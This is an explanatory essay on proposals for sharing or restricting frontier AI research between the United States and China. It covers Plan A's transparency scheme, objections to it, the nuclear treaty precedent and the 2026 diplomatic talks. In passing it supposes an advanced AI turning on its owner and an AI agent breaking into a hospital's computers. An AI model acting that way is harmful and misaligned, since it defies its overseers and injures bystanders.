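Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let the public, including each country's rivals, see nearly all frontier research under a central rule of "total research transparency". Model weights would stay secret. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

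Companies would still own the data centres where they did frontier research, but American and Chinese auditors would monitor the sites. The plan would divide the information inside into two stores. One would hold the weights, some of the training data and some settings, and no person could look at it directly. The other would hold the code, the prompts and the reasoning that models write while they work. Researchers on site could search this store, and anyone outside could request material from it. Anything that left the building would also go into a free public database.

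Outsiders could buy computing time in these centres and run experiments on the newest models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers. Ordinary customers would use finished models in separate data centres, and their conversations would not become public.

To protect the weights, the plan limits the data leaving each research centre to about a megabyte a second. At that rate, two thousand pages of text would leave in six seconds. The weights of a model like R1 would take about eight days:

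671 GB ÷ 1 MB per second = 671,000 seconds, about 7.8 days

Eight days is not much protection, although stealing the largest models would take longer. The public record probably matters more, since anyone could inspect it and a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research material.

The AI Futures Project also considered more secretive arrangements and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under each.

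| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share expected to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, while outsiders get edited reports | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send anything out | about 14% |

It calls these very rough guesses. The first figure is below 100% because some progress comes from large datasets, which the plan would not fully release. Under filtered transparency, researchers would still remember what they had seen. Keeping the public out would therefore reduce the leak by less than a third, while making it much harder for independent scientists to check whether the work is safe.

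The follower, smaller companies and other countries gain most from this openness. One of the plan's aims is to help them catch up, to reduce the risk that a few companies or one government gains enormous power. In Gan's simple model, doubling the rate at which techniques cross would eventually cut a six-month lead to three months. The leader would keep any advantage in chips, data and unreleased weights unless the deal limited those too.

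A secret programme could copy everything in the public database and contribute nothing. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that such a programme still couldn't keep up using smuggled chips. According to the interview's summary, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and monitor. If techniques become three times as efficient each year, then even with all of the other 1%, a secret programme would need techniques about four years ahead of the public ones to match the monitored data centres combined, since four years of progress would make techniques 81 times as efficient.

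Inspectors would look for hidden chips, as they would under a compute-only cap. They could also look for well-known researchers who had disappeared from the public record. Such disappearances would be informative again because everyone else's work would be visible.

### The case for openness and its price

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, supports total transparency because she has tried to work without it. In 2026 she ran a review of the risk that AI companies might lose control of their models, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part voluntarily.

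METR had to decide in advance what to ask and explain how each question related to that risk. It couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they wanted from the published version. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything they had received. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the staff about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

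If the research were open, outside scientists could explore it before deciding what was important. It would also be easy to check whether a company obeyed a rule, because anyone could look. Cotra expects researchers at competing companies to be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and a motive to report violations.

She acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to hand over extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely, and her job is to help build one. Her experience is strong evidence that voluntary questionnaires miss things, but weaker evidence that the whole world needs to see the research, because auditors with full access might find most of the same problems.

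### Objections to Plan A

The most relevant objection to openness is that it could spread a dangerous technique. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, a reader argued that researchers might publish a method so efficient that anyone could build superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader proposed restricting advanced research to people with security clearances and having American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories.

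Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to harsher measures if governments wanted them. Another participant pointed out that the reader's alternative would leave both governments knowing the dangerous method, so either could use it in secret. A third doubted that a small laboratory could find such a method, because about 90% of past gains depended on scale. That matches what Gundlach and colleagues found with tiny models, but results from tiny models are a weak basis for deciding what is safe to publish.

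The two sides also disagree about whether openness speeds up research. The plan predicts that companies will invest less in new techniques if competitors see each discovery at once. It would also have governments limit progress directly. The reader replied that most advances in AI came from researchers who gave their ideas away, as Google did with the transformer. Both effects are plausible. Companies might stop paying for discoveries they can't keep secret, while academics, who publish for credit, would have more to build on.

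The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how the two countries would watch each other but not how they would settle disagreements. In the plan, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. Plan A's writers replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and thought even this loose arrangement was better than no deal. That doesn't solve the problem of timing, because laboratories everywhere would have read about the method before the presidents agreed, and a ban couldn't remove that knowledge.

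The essay also questions whether China would want the deal, since it might expect to catch up anyway. The authors accepted that this would weaken China's reasons for joining, but said it would strengthen America's, because the side losing ground has more to gain from an agreement. Finally, the essay warns that governments able to monitor every large data centre could read almost everything people ask an AI to do. The authors replied that the plan could allow much more private use, and they expected worse surveillance without a deal.

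Semafor compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, self-interest and greed. Plan A itself puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at only 5% to 20%.

### What the nuclear treaty forbids and promises

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for restricting some knowledge while sharing other knowledge. In Article I, the members with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them or help other countries make them. Article III requires safeguards on nuclear material. Article IV provides for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

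The exchange gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to join. Scher and colleagues use the same incentive in their draft, which presumes that members may buy AI chips and outsiders may not. An AI treaty could also offer members safety methods, or access to models that their own companies couldn't build.

Peaceful and military projects often need the same knowledge. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Separating peaceful from dangerous uses would be even harder with AI techniques, because a training method that makes a model better at medical research may also make it better at attacking computer networks.

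The nuclear treaty mainly bars countries that have nuclear weapons from helping other countries get them. It did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from improving their own bombs or require them to share designs. A similar AI treaty might keep advanced techniques from other countries, but it wouldn't settle which techniques should pass between the United States and China.

Another difference, according to Kokotajlo, is that an advanced AI system might turn on its owner, while a nuclear arsenal is unlikely to. He argues that this gives the leading country more reason to restrain itself than it had with nuclear weapons, but the argument will persuade only governments that share his fear.

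Safety methods are the obvious techniques for rivals to exchange. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, considers binding agreements unlikely for now but thinks the two countries could share some techniques. He gives the example of a method that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which each side should want even an adversary to adopt. However, there is no agreed way to measure those percentages, and some methods improve both safety and capability, as OpenAI's InstructGPT method did.

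### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By late November 2026, the United States and China had announced no agreement to restrict or exchange AI techniques. They had agreed to talk about AI risks, warn each other of serious incidents and keep people involved in military decisions.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to an official dialogue on AI after their May summit in Beijing. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi approved a channel for such alerts when they met in Washington later that month. The White House did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας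 για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

Testing is the topic in the talks that comes closest to techniques. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

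Even an exchange about testing could pass on some useful knowledge. Sheehan warns that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it. He suggests that if detailed exchanges seem too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi would create some common safeguards, but TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* doesn't describe them.

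A deal on techniques looks unlikely soon. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump opposes sharing the American lead with China, and that the experts it interviewed did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

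The incident channel will raise a small version of the inspection problem. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials will want to know why, and a full answer might reveal how the company trained it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.
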